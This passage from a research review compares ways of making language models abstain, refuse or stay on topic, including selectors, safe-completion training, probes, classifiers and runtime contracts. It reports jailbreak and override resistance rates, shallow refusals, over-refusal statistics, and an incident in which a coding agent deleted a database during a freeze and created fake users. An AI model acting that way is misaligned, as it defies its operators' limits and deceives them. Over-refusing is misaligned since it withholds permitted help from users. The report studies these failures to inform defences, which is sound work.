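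The selector that needs the least compute prompts Qwen to judge whether its own draft is true and uses the relative probabilities of "True" and "False". These probabilities were badly overconfident, so Terven and colleagues fitted a correction (calibration) using 500 further questions. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model as another selector that predicts whether a draft is right. They trained it on 8,000 drafts for 2,000 questions and calibrated it the same way.

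They tried four versions of the reinforcement learning recipe, which differed in how many replies training compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. They trained each version, and the selector, three times with different random seeds. The results below are averages over two thresholds, 65% and 85%, that were not used in the reinforcement learning.

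| Method | Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of those given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in a prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Model's own judgment, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none given | 0 |

A system that answered everything correctly would score 0.25. The trained selector beat the calibrated judgment by 0.018 (99% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.026), and beat it with all three seeds. Fitting a new correction to the model's own judgment with the same 8,000 drafts left that judgment's score unchanged, so the extra data alone didn't explain the gain.

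One version of reinforcement learning happened to answer almost exactly as many questions as the selector, 31.0%. Its answers were wrong 25.7% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the selector.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Terven and colleagues saved time by giving each reinforcement learning run only 504 questions, about a quarter of what the selector had. Even so, a run took about three times as long as training a selector. The differences between the four versions also changed direction from seed to seed. For example, making the penalty match the stated threshold helped with two seeds and hurt with the third. The experiment shows that this setup was unreliable with this amount of training, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention. In the team's earlier experiments, replacing the 1-or-0 reward with the three-way one raised the same model's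 score on TriviaQA by 0.17.

The automatic grading was also too strict, marking any answer wrong that didn't match a listed form. When a person reviewed 62 replies marked wrong, 40 were acceptable. The sample was not random, so the true error rate is unknown. Correcting these cases barely changed the selector's lead. The same grading supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning and the labels for the selector, and may have worsened the performance of both.

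### Equal coverage

A model can look more reliable just because it answers fewer questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. To compare two methods fairly, the researchers adjust the selector's threshold until it answers as many questions as the trained model, then count the errors.

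A method can make fewer errors at the same coverage by getting more answers right or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by tracking what happened to each of the starting model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 398 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong. The table shows what their results imply for TruthRL and for a selector on the untrained model when both answer 727 of the 1,000.

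| | TruthRL | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to begin with | 398 | 398 |
| Errors withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Net errors corrected | 45 | 0 |
| Errors shown to the user | 118 | 161 |
| Error rate among answers shown | 16.2% | 22.1% |

The selector based on semantic entropy was just as good as TruthRL at finding wrong answers, and TruthRL's advantage came entirely from getting more questions right. The selector samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model is unsure. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. A selector based only on the probabilities of the answer's words did much worse, at 59%.

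If most of the benefit comes from better answers, a developer can train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a selector. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS. They rewarded the model with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. They compared TAPS with TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to say when it is unsure, and with UCPO, a reinforcement learning method meant to keep the model from always abstaining. Each row of the table gives average error rates at the coverage of the method named on the left.

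| Method compared | Trained to abstain | Probe on the untrained model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO but was about level with TruthRL. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average, but this lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

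Mohamadi and colleagues found a small advantage for training. They compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence, whose answers were shown only when that confidence was above the matching threshold. With λ at 5, both answered about 87% of the mathematics problems, and 94.0% of the answers from Reinforced Hesitation were right, compared with 93.3% from the other model. With λ at 10, Reinforced Hesitation was more accurate and answered many more problems. However, the stated confidence was not separately calibrated, and results from Terven and colleagues suggest that calibration can matter a great deal.

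Accuracy training can make it harder for a selector to tell which answers to withhold. In Llama 3.1 8B, it often weakened the signals that semantic entropy and similar methods rely on. Refitting the probe to the trained model largely avoided the problem, but a probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

### Collapse into always or never abstaining

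If the penalty for wrong answers is too high for the model's ability, the average answer loses points at the start of training, so the model can quickly improve its score by abstaining on everything. Once every reply in a group abstains, they all score 0 and GRPO has no signal to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically for training that starts with a negative average reward. The KL penalty, which normally pulls a model back towards its starting behaviour, can also become ineffective.

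The experiments mostly fit this account. Granite was right on 47% of the medical questions before training, well below the 65% threshold at which it stopped answering. Qwen was right on 68% and kept answering. In Reinforced Hesitation, the model for logic puzzles abstained on everything at a penalty of 20. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles a quarter of the way through training, but that rate later fell to 10%. A negative start doesn't always end in collapse, though. Some of the medical models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained began that way and still answered a minority of questions.

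The opposite failure occurs when a model never tries abstaining. Granite almost never said "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems, so training had no abstentions to reward, and afterwards Granite still never abstained on them. Terven and colleagues point out that when every reply in a group is an answer, raising the penalty in their reward lowers all the scores equally and so has no effect.

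Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Only 57% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained, so it had not learned which problems to abstain on.

A selector can also end up showing almost nothing. At the 85% threshold, the selector that used a calibrated version of Qwen's own judgment released two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers. This is much easier to fix, though, because the drafts still exist and the developer can lower the threshold or replace the selector.

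### New datasets

Terven and colleagues also tested their systems on 500 questions from NQ-Open, which are based on real web searches, without refitting anything. Every method scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The trained selector scored highest, at −0.012, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The four versions of reinforcement learning scored between −0.023 and −0.077. After the partial correction for harsh grading, the selector's score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

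On NQ-Open questions, the selector still scored a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the model's own judgment. But its probabilities were too high. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it released were right. The model gets far more questions wrong on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA, so a correction fitted on TriviaQA probably overestimates how many answers are right. A developer could refit the correction on a few hundred questions from the new source, but Terven and colleagues did not test this.

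Like Kadir's release rule, a selector guarantees only that the software applies the check. It blocks every answer that scores below 0.65, but it doesn't ensure that 65% of the answers it releases are right.

Reinforced Hesitation transferred better in an easier test. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA and tested it on MedQA, which has much longer questions about individual patients. With λ at 2, which sets a threshold of 67%, selective accuracy was 76% on MedMCQA and 73% on MedQA. Both sets are four-option medical exams of similar difficulty for this model, so moving between them was a smaller change than moving from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their results don't measure transfer.

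### Changing the threshold later

A hospital and a quiz app might use the same model but tolerate different error rates. With a selector, each can set its own threshold. When Terven and colleagues raised the threshold from 65% to 85%, the selector's coverage on TriviaQA fell from about 41% to 21%, and its error rate fell from 16% to 11%. The same change in the prompt of a model trained by reinforcement learning lowered coverage by only about two percentage points.

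Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained one model with a range of penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt. Moving from the lowest penalty to the highest changed its abstention rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained only on the average penalty.

Training a separate model for each threshold doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than 5 points, and a higher reward for abstaining sometimes led to more answers. Coverage changed much more for the medical models in Reinforced Hesitation, which answered 54%, 21% and 7% of questions at penalties of 1, 2 and 5.

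Developers can combine the approaches by adding a selector to TruthRL. The selector can withhold more answers but can't restore any that the model declined to draft. Zhang and colleagues found that this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage and did worse as coverage approached TruthRL's own.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead put several trained models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing each unanswered problem to a less cautious one. On the mathematics problems, the sequence got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Leaving out the last model, which was trained without a penalty, reduced wrong answers from 10.0% to 6.9% and left 4.6% of problems unanswered. A developer can therefore choose among a few levels of caution, but has to train and run several models.

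A selector can stop the model before it finishes a draft. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, used a small probe to estimate the chance of success after every token and stopped the model when the estimate fell below an adjustable threshold. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When the threshold was strict enough to stop 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other stopping methods they tested. Stopping early also saves the computation needed to finish solutions that would probably have been wrong.

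## What do harmful and off-topic requests show about the two approaches?

The large AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and also run classifiers around the models. Recent training has reduced both leaks and needless refusals, largely by scoring what a reply contains instead of how suspicious the request looks. But trained limits often hold less well on kinds of request that weren't in the training. Checks outside the model can now add very little overhead and seldom stop harmless requests, though that depends on dangerous requests being rare. A blocked user also still needs something useful in place of the reply.

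### Why refuse-or-comply produces both errors

Ordinary refusal training labels each request in the training data "comply" or "refuse" and rewards the model for matching the label. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle the resulting behavior can be. They gave o3, which was trained this way, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. It answered one in full and flatly refused the other.

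A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model assigns probability q to "refuse" being the right label. Refusing earns an average reward of q and complying earns 1 − q, so a model that maximizes reward refuses whenever q is above 50%. It gives the complete answer at 45% and nothing at 55%. If its estimates are accurate, 100 requests at 45% will include about 45 leaks, and 100 requests at 55% will include about 45 needless refusals. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, because the text often doesn't reveal which purpose the user has.

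### Scoring the reply instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, replaces the two labels with a score for the reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to reason about a written safety policy and choose one of three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without the dangerous detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Two reward models then score each reply from 0 to 1 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is

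reward = helpfulness × safety

Safety is 1 for a reply that keeps to the policy, 0 for a serious violation and somewhere in between for a borderline one. A reply can score well on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. Here are invented scores for five replies to a dual-use request:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
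| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores avoids the difficult choice of penalty that TutorRL's developers had to make. A serious violation earns nothing, however helpful, if the safety model recognises it. In this example, the full details would earn more than the general overview only if the safety model gave a perfect score to over 70% of such violations. A bare refusal also earns very little, which discourages over-blocking. However, the last row shows that a reply slightly over the limit can earn more than one within it, so the reward still allows a small loss of safety in exchange for more help.

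Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe replies to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which rates a plain refusal lowest and a refusal with safety information higher.

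Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached a similar conclusion on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. So the safe-completion training mostly made the model more useful without making it less safe, though about one reply in ten still seemed unsafe to the reviewers.

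The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same shift on the wider set of prompts.

### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card describes how an AI company tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still organises its safety tests around safe completions. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6, refuses fewer harmless ones and adds fewer unnecessary warnings. OpenAI ran these tests without its safeguards outside the model, so they measure the model's own behaviour.

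Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In other tests, users tried to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time, much better than the tutors did when students pressed for the answer. But OpenAI trains Astra against an automated attacker from the same programme that supplies the tests, and students may try things that the attacker doesn't.

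Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two products built on the same model, shows that a system prompt can prevent most of the harmful replies that remain after training. Without a system prompt or the outside safeguards, 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, the harmless share rose to 99.53%, which eliminated about nine in ten of the harmful replies, while refusals of the harmless requests rose to only 0.34%.

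Many of the failures without the prompt resemble a tutor leaking an answer in the form of a hint. The model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case, it would not name a dose of an illegal drug but described how to inject the drug more safely. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of these replies discouraged drug use, but a test that only checked for a refusal would have passed them. In longer conversations, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, much as the tutors did.

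Newer models don't always reduce both errors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests about cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in its coding tests, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Restricting a model to chosen topics

A shop's order-tracking assistant should decline even a harmless question about medicine. No training data can cover everything it should decline, because that includes almost anything a person could ask. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods handle this, including on kinds of request absent from training.

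The simplest method was a system prompt that listed the allowed tasks and told the model to decline everything else. All the other methods also used this prompt. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to off-topic requests, and DPO taught it to prefer that reply to an answer.

Two methods used the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it reads a request. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's ability to answer off-topic requests. The training pushes the internal states for those requests away from their original values, while keeping the states for allowed requests nearly unchanged. A probe, like the ones used for abstention, is a runtime check that uses the internal states to decide whether the model may reply. It does not change the model.

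The table shows results for Mistral 7B in two experiments. The first figure in each cell is from a model allowed to do language tasks, such as judging sentiment and summarising, and trained with mathematics and programming as off-topic examples. The second is from a model with these two groups of tasks swapped.

| Method | Allowed requests rejected | Off-topic requests rejected, kinds seen in training | Off-topic requests rejected, new kinds |
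|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| DPO | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Every method except the prompt looked nearly perfect on the kinds of off-topic request it had seen. On new kinds, the fine-tuned models answered about half or more of the requests they should have declined. DPO did better but still answered many. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of request would miss these failures.

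The probe and the circuit breakers held up much better, although the probe is a runtime check and the circuit breakers are a form of training. Both use the model's internal states instead of teaching it to produce a particular sentence. They also rejected more allowed requests in most cases. The results varied a good deal around the averages. The probe's 19%, for example, has a spread of 21 points.

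Fine-tuning works better when the training includes more varied off-topic requests. It also improved performance on the allowed tasks, since the researchers trained on correct answers to them. In the first experiment, the score on those tasks rose from 0.25 with the prompt alone to 0.46 with fine-tuning. Circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small changes in training length could greatly alter their performance. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if varied examples are available. The probe worked poorly on smaller models, and all the models in the study are small and old by current standards.

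A gate of this kind can act before the model writes anything. *SCOPE* (2026) proposes one for customer-service systems, partly to avoid wasting computation on replies the system would discard. A tutor can't rely on such a gate alone, because the student's question is usually on topic and only the reply can reveal too much.

### Refusals that rest on the opening words

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can therefore make forbidden replies rare by changing only how replies begin, and researchers call the resulting refusals shallow. Suppose 80% of a model's replies to some request open in a way that leads to the answer. If training cuts this to 0.1%, a full answer becomes 800 times less likely, even if the model would continue after such an opening exactly as before. Counting refusals cannot show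 whether training changed more than the opening.

An extended version of the topic study, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), provides some indirect evidence. It compared the model's internal states before and after training at each position in the prompt. Fine-tuning and DPO changed the states only near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. Circuit breakers also held up better against adversarial prompts. The researchers think the more widespread changes may explain this, but they did not test it directly, and they did not measure states in the reply.

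Commercial models still have this weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 regressed slightly on how easily the opening of a reply sways the rest, although it improved on most other measures of alignment. The Fable 5.1 replies that began with a refusal and then gave practical details show a related problem, since an appropriate opening did not keep the rest within the limit.

Safe-completion training should help because its reward depends on the whole reply, so a refusal followed by dangerous details scores badly. But it doesn't guarantee a deeper change, since the model can still get most of the reward by changing how its replies begin. A runtime check on the finished reply doesn't depend on how the reply begins, though recognising a leak is still difficult.

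### How later training can weaken a limit

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job. This changes the same weights that produce its refusals, and the new examples may contain nothing that reinforces refusing. A trained limit can therefore weaken even if nobody intends to remove it.

In the topic study's first experiment, the model rejected 42% of new kinds of off-topic request with only the prompt, and 28% after fine-tuning with the same prompt still in place. It had learned to reject the kinds of request in its training examples but followed the general instruction less often. This did not happen in the other experiment, where the rate rose from 28% to 52%.

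Training on tutoring conversations had the same effect in the *CoDAE* experiments, where one version of the fine-tuning data made Llama 3.1 give the answer much more often. Both projects were trying to strengthen a limit, so there is even less reason to expect the limit to survive fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose.

Trained limits can also weaken from one release to the next. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 gave harmless replies to 97.09% of harmful requests, compared with 94.67% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5, released between the two, scored 96.34%, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to requests about illegal drugs. A developer therefore has to retest a trained limit after each change to the model.

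Further training can change a model's internal states, so a probe that reads them may stop working and need refitting, as the abstention probes did after accuracy training. Code that checks the text of a reply keeps working when the model changes because it doesn't depend on those states.

### What the laboratories' classifiers cost

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers screened requests and replies separately. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules about what Claude may discuss. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

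Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that judges each reply together with the request. That change more than halved successful jailbreaks in human testing but raised the computing cost by 50%. (Pisan's judge, by contrast, never sees the student's message.)

Anthropic reduced the extra compute by checking in two stages. A probe on Claude's internal states screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the compute for a reply, the larger classifier adds 30%, and the probe passes on 3% of exchanges. The average increase is then 0.1% + 0.03 × 30%, or 1%. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because its flag alone doesn't block a reply.

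The real figures are also low:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |

The refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the cost is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. In over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic found one serious vulnerability. These remain the latest overall figures for a laboratory's classifiers, and *Exstill* (2026) used them in November when describing how companies screen traffic.

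The overall refusal rate may understate how often people asking about chemistry or biology are needlessly refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the new system, compares classifiers by their refusal rates on production traffic, most of which probably has nothing to do with weapons. If one request in 100 concerned chemistry or biology and all the needless refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for that group.

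The low overhead may not carry over to tutoring either. Few exchanges with a general chatbot come near the subject of weapons, but a large share of a tutor's replies come close to revealing the answer. If the first stage sent half of them on to the next stage, the overhead in the invented example above would be about 15% instead of 1%. This difference also helps explain why Kadir's checks replaced so many of a tutor's replies, while Anthropic's classifiers refused so few.

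Anthropic has accepted much more over-blocking where it considers the danger greater. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic could loosen the limit within weeks without retraining Fable 5.

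Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new, stricter classifier for cyberattacks that blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The later Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5.

A limit enforced at runtime can also differ between users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved people and organisations. Trained behaviour can also vary by user if the model receives a signal about the user. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as high risk.

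OpenAI publishes no comparable percentage for its classifiers. It reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra whenever the model uses tools, but that system looks for misbehaviour by the model as well as harmful requests. OpenAI also has Safety Reasoner, a model that assesses content against written policies. According to *Exstill*, it sometimes runs alongside the conversation to avoid delaying it, so, like Pisan's nightly review, it can finish too late to stop a reply.

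### One model with three kinds of enforcement

Laboratories change the model and its safeguards together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, kept the model fixed and changed only how the system enforced its rules. Their application uses Claude Sonnet 4 to write briefings about Korean companies. It must not recommend buying or selling shares or reveal internal records.

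In the first version, the prompt stated these rules and nothing checked the reply. The second added a guardrail, a separate filter that could pass a reply, remove parts of it or refuse. In the third, the application's own code checked the reply and, if the reply failed, sent a briefing that a program had assembled from approved facts. Each version handled every scenario three times, including 30 ordinary scenarios and 10 that invited the model to break a rule.

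| Enforcement | Replies that broke a rule | Ordinary requests refused, out of 90 | Rule-breaking scenarios blocked, out of 30 | Useful replies, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Added guardrail | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 |
| Checks in the code, with a fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

With the prompt alone, the model broke a rule every time a scenario was set up to elicit a violation. The guardrail and the application both stopped all of these violations. The main difference was that the guardrail could then only refuse or cut text, while the application had a complete briefing ready. A guardrail with the same fallback might have done just as well, but Ahn and Kim did not test one. Their guardrail was their own stand-in for commercial products. It refused needlessly four times, which is too few to distinguish reliably from none.

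The perfect score for usefulness may not mean the briefings were good, because the measure seems to count only whether the user got one. The guardrail's 88 is exactly 120 minus the 32 replies it blocked, and the prompt-only version scored 120 even though 30 of its replies broke a rule. Kadir's fallbacks for tutors were safe but noticeably less helpful than the model's own replies. An approved fact about a company's revenue is useful to almost anyone who asks about it, while a good hint depends on what a particular student has misunderstood.

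In a separate test with three models, all 270 runs passed the checks that the code enforced, but 72 failed some other requirement, such as citing the selected sources or following the required structure. The software detected and recorded these failures but did not correct them all, so the code guaranteed only some of the briefing's requirements.

The rules were also unusually easy to check. Code can detect phrases such as "target price" or the format of an internal record much more reliably than it can tell whether a hint gives away a solution. The 30 violations came from only ten scenarios, all with one model from 2025. A newer model that resists attempts to override its instructions might have broken fewer rules. The study did not test a model trained to follow the rules, so it compares enforcement with prompting but not with training.

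## When should a limit be trained, enforced or both?

Runtime enforcement suits limits that can be written exactly in code or that depend on who is asking. Training suits the parts of withholding that need judgement, such as choosing a good hint, and the trained behaviour stays with the model when anyone can download its weights. Most tutors need both. But adding a runtime check to a trained tutor may help less than you would expect from the leakage rates of each method alone, because the check may miss the kinds of leaks that remain after training.

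### The case for runtime contracts

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot rely on training to make AI agents safe. They focus on agents that run code, send messages and change databases. They want the software around an agent to block dangerous actions before they happen, and to accept a task as finished only when there is evidence, such as a successful test run. They base this argument on five mismatches between what training provides and what a deployed agent needs. The last column covers how far each one applies to a tutor.

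| Training provides | Deployment needs | Relevance to a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| A learned approximation of people's preferences | An exact rule | Applies to "no code" but not to "don't give too much away" |
| Behaviour learned from limited examples | A limit that holds for any input | Applies, but checks also miss unfamiliar leaks |
| The model's own account of its actions | A log that others can replay | Applies |
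| Plausible claims | Claims that software can verify | Applies mainly to abstention |
| One layer of defence | Several independent layers | Applies, but training can be one of the layers |

For the first mismatch, Ng and colleagues give the example of software that asks a person for approval before an agent runs a command. A tutor's ban on code is the same kind of rule. If an agent gets round such a rule, the violation is visible and a developer can fix it within hours, whereas a model that exploits a reward model may do so unnoticed.

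No exact rule can identify every hint that reveals too much, so a tutor also needs a judge or a classifier, which is usually a trained model itself. Ng and colleagues count classifiers among their runtime layers because a classifier's task is narrower and easier to monitor. That is a fair point, but the first two mismatches still apply to classifiers, as shown by the leaks that Kadir's verifier missed.

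Ng and colleagues respond to the objection that open-ended tasks have no checkable standard. They say that a contract controls an agent's effects, not its thinking, and that tasks without such a standard are outside its scope. By that reasoning, a contract can ban solution code but can do little to ensure that a hint is good.

### What the 52 incidents show

Ng and colleagues also collected 52 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working runtime layer would have prevented 40 of them and limited the harm in 11. They attributed only one mainly to the model's own goals. In one of the 52 incidents, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on code changes and then created 4,000 fake users. In another, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that a chatbot had invented. Requiring approval for the deletion would very probably have stopped the first,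 and looking up the citations would very probably have stopped the second.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers judged what would have happened and nobody reran the incidents with the missing layer in place. The researchers acknowledge that the survey shows a recurring pattern but does not prove what caused each incident. They also assumed that the layer would work, which is reasonable for an approval step but much less so for a filter that has to interpret meaning.

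The survey did not assess whether better training could also have prevented these incidents. A better-trained model might have left the database alone or admitted that it knew of no suitable cases. A list of incidents also leaves out every failure that training prevented. The 40 incidents are a good reason to add runtime checks, but they don't show that training matters less.

Xiao and colleagues tested customer-service agents on 40 tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and hotels. The operating procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash and took about two seconds per task without enforcement.

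| Enforcement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judging each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts checked by code | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The contracts stopped nearly all the forbidden tasks and blocked almost none of the permitted ones. The judging model stopped just as many forbidden tasks but also blocked most of the permitted ones. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still stopped 98%.

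This setting strongly favours contracts because the procedures consist of conditions that code can test, such as a maximum refund. The experiment also included no model trained to follow the procedures. In a separate test of attacks hidden in documents an agent reads, 82% of the attacks that the contracts missed involved no harmful tool call. Some of these worked through the agent's written reply, which is also where a tutor leaks answers.

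### What training adds

Training can improve a poor hint that obeys the rule, while a runtime check can only stop a draft or send it back. *LearnLM* (2024), Google's report on its tutoring model, compares LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from. Teaching experts who read transcripts of both preferred LearnLM by an average of 13% on the report's preference scale. The people who had played the learners in those conversations had no clear preference.

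A trained limit also stays in the model when someone downloads it. That person can run the model without the checks its developer recommends, but removing the trained limit takes some work, though possibly not much. Ng and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on about ten harmless examples weakened safety training by more than 30%. For a downloadable tutor, training therefore offers some protection against students but little against a determined person who controls the model.

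### Changing the rule and checking what happened

Different courses need different limits. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a practice tutor that withholds final answers, a course assistant that releases the answers to a practice exam one at a time, and a problem generator that shows worked answers on request. The *LearnLM* team concluded from feedback by schools and companies that fine-tuning a model for each application is impractical because it is expensive, needs maintenance and must be redone as base models improve. Pisan keeps the teaching rules outside the model so they can change without retraining.

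A prompt is just as quick to change, but teachers may not trust the AI to follow it. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) found a ban on direct answers in 19.6% of the prompts that teachers wrote for a classroom AI. The teachers knew that the system's own prompt already discouraged direct answers. The researchers think the teachers repeated the instruction partly because they doubted that giving it once would be enough.

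Enforcement is also better for permissions that differ between users, because software can look them up in trusted records. It is better for audits as well. Pisan's system logs the limit, the checks' verdicts, the delay and the cost for every turn. Xiao and colleagues can replay a recorded session and always get the same verdict, with the rule that the agent broke. A developer can log a trained model's replies, but the log won't show which rule, if any, led the model to withhold. Repeatable verdicts are only possible for rules that code can test, since a judge may give different verdicts on the same reply.

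### Delay and price

Training a limit into a model adds no checking step, while enforcing it at runtime adds a delay that depends on the type of check. Xiao and colleagues' contracts took 0.16 milliseconds per action, compared with about 50 for a classifier and 500 for a filter that uses a language model.

A judge that reads the finished reply adds more delay than its own running time. If a model takes eight seconds to write a reply, the student sees nothing for those eight seconds and then waits for the verdict, instead of starting to read almost at once. Pisan reduces this delay by using the judge only on risky turns.

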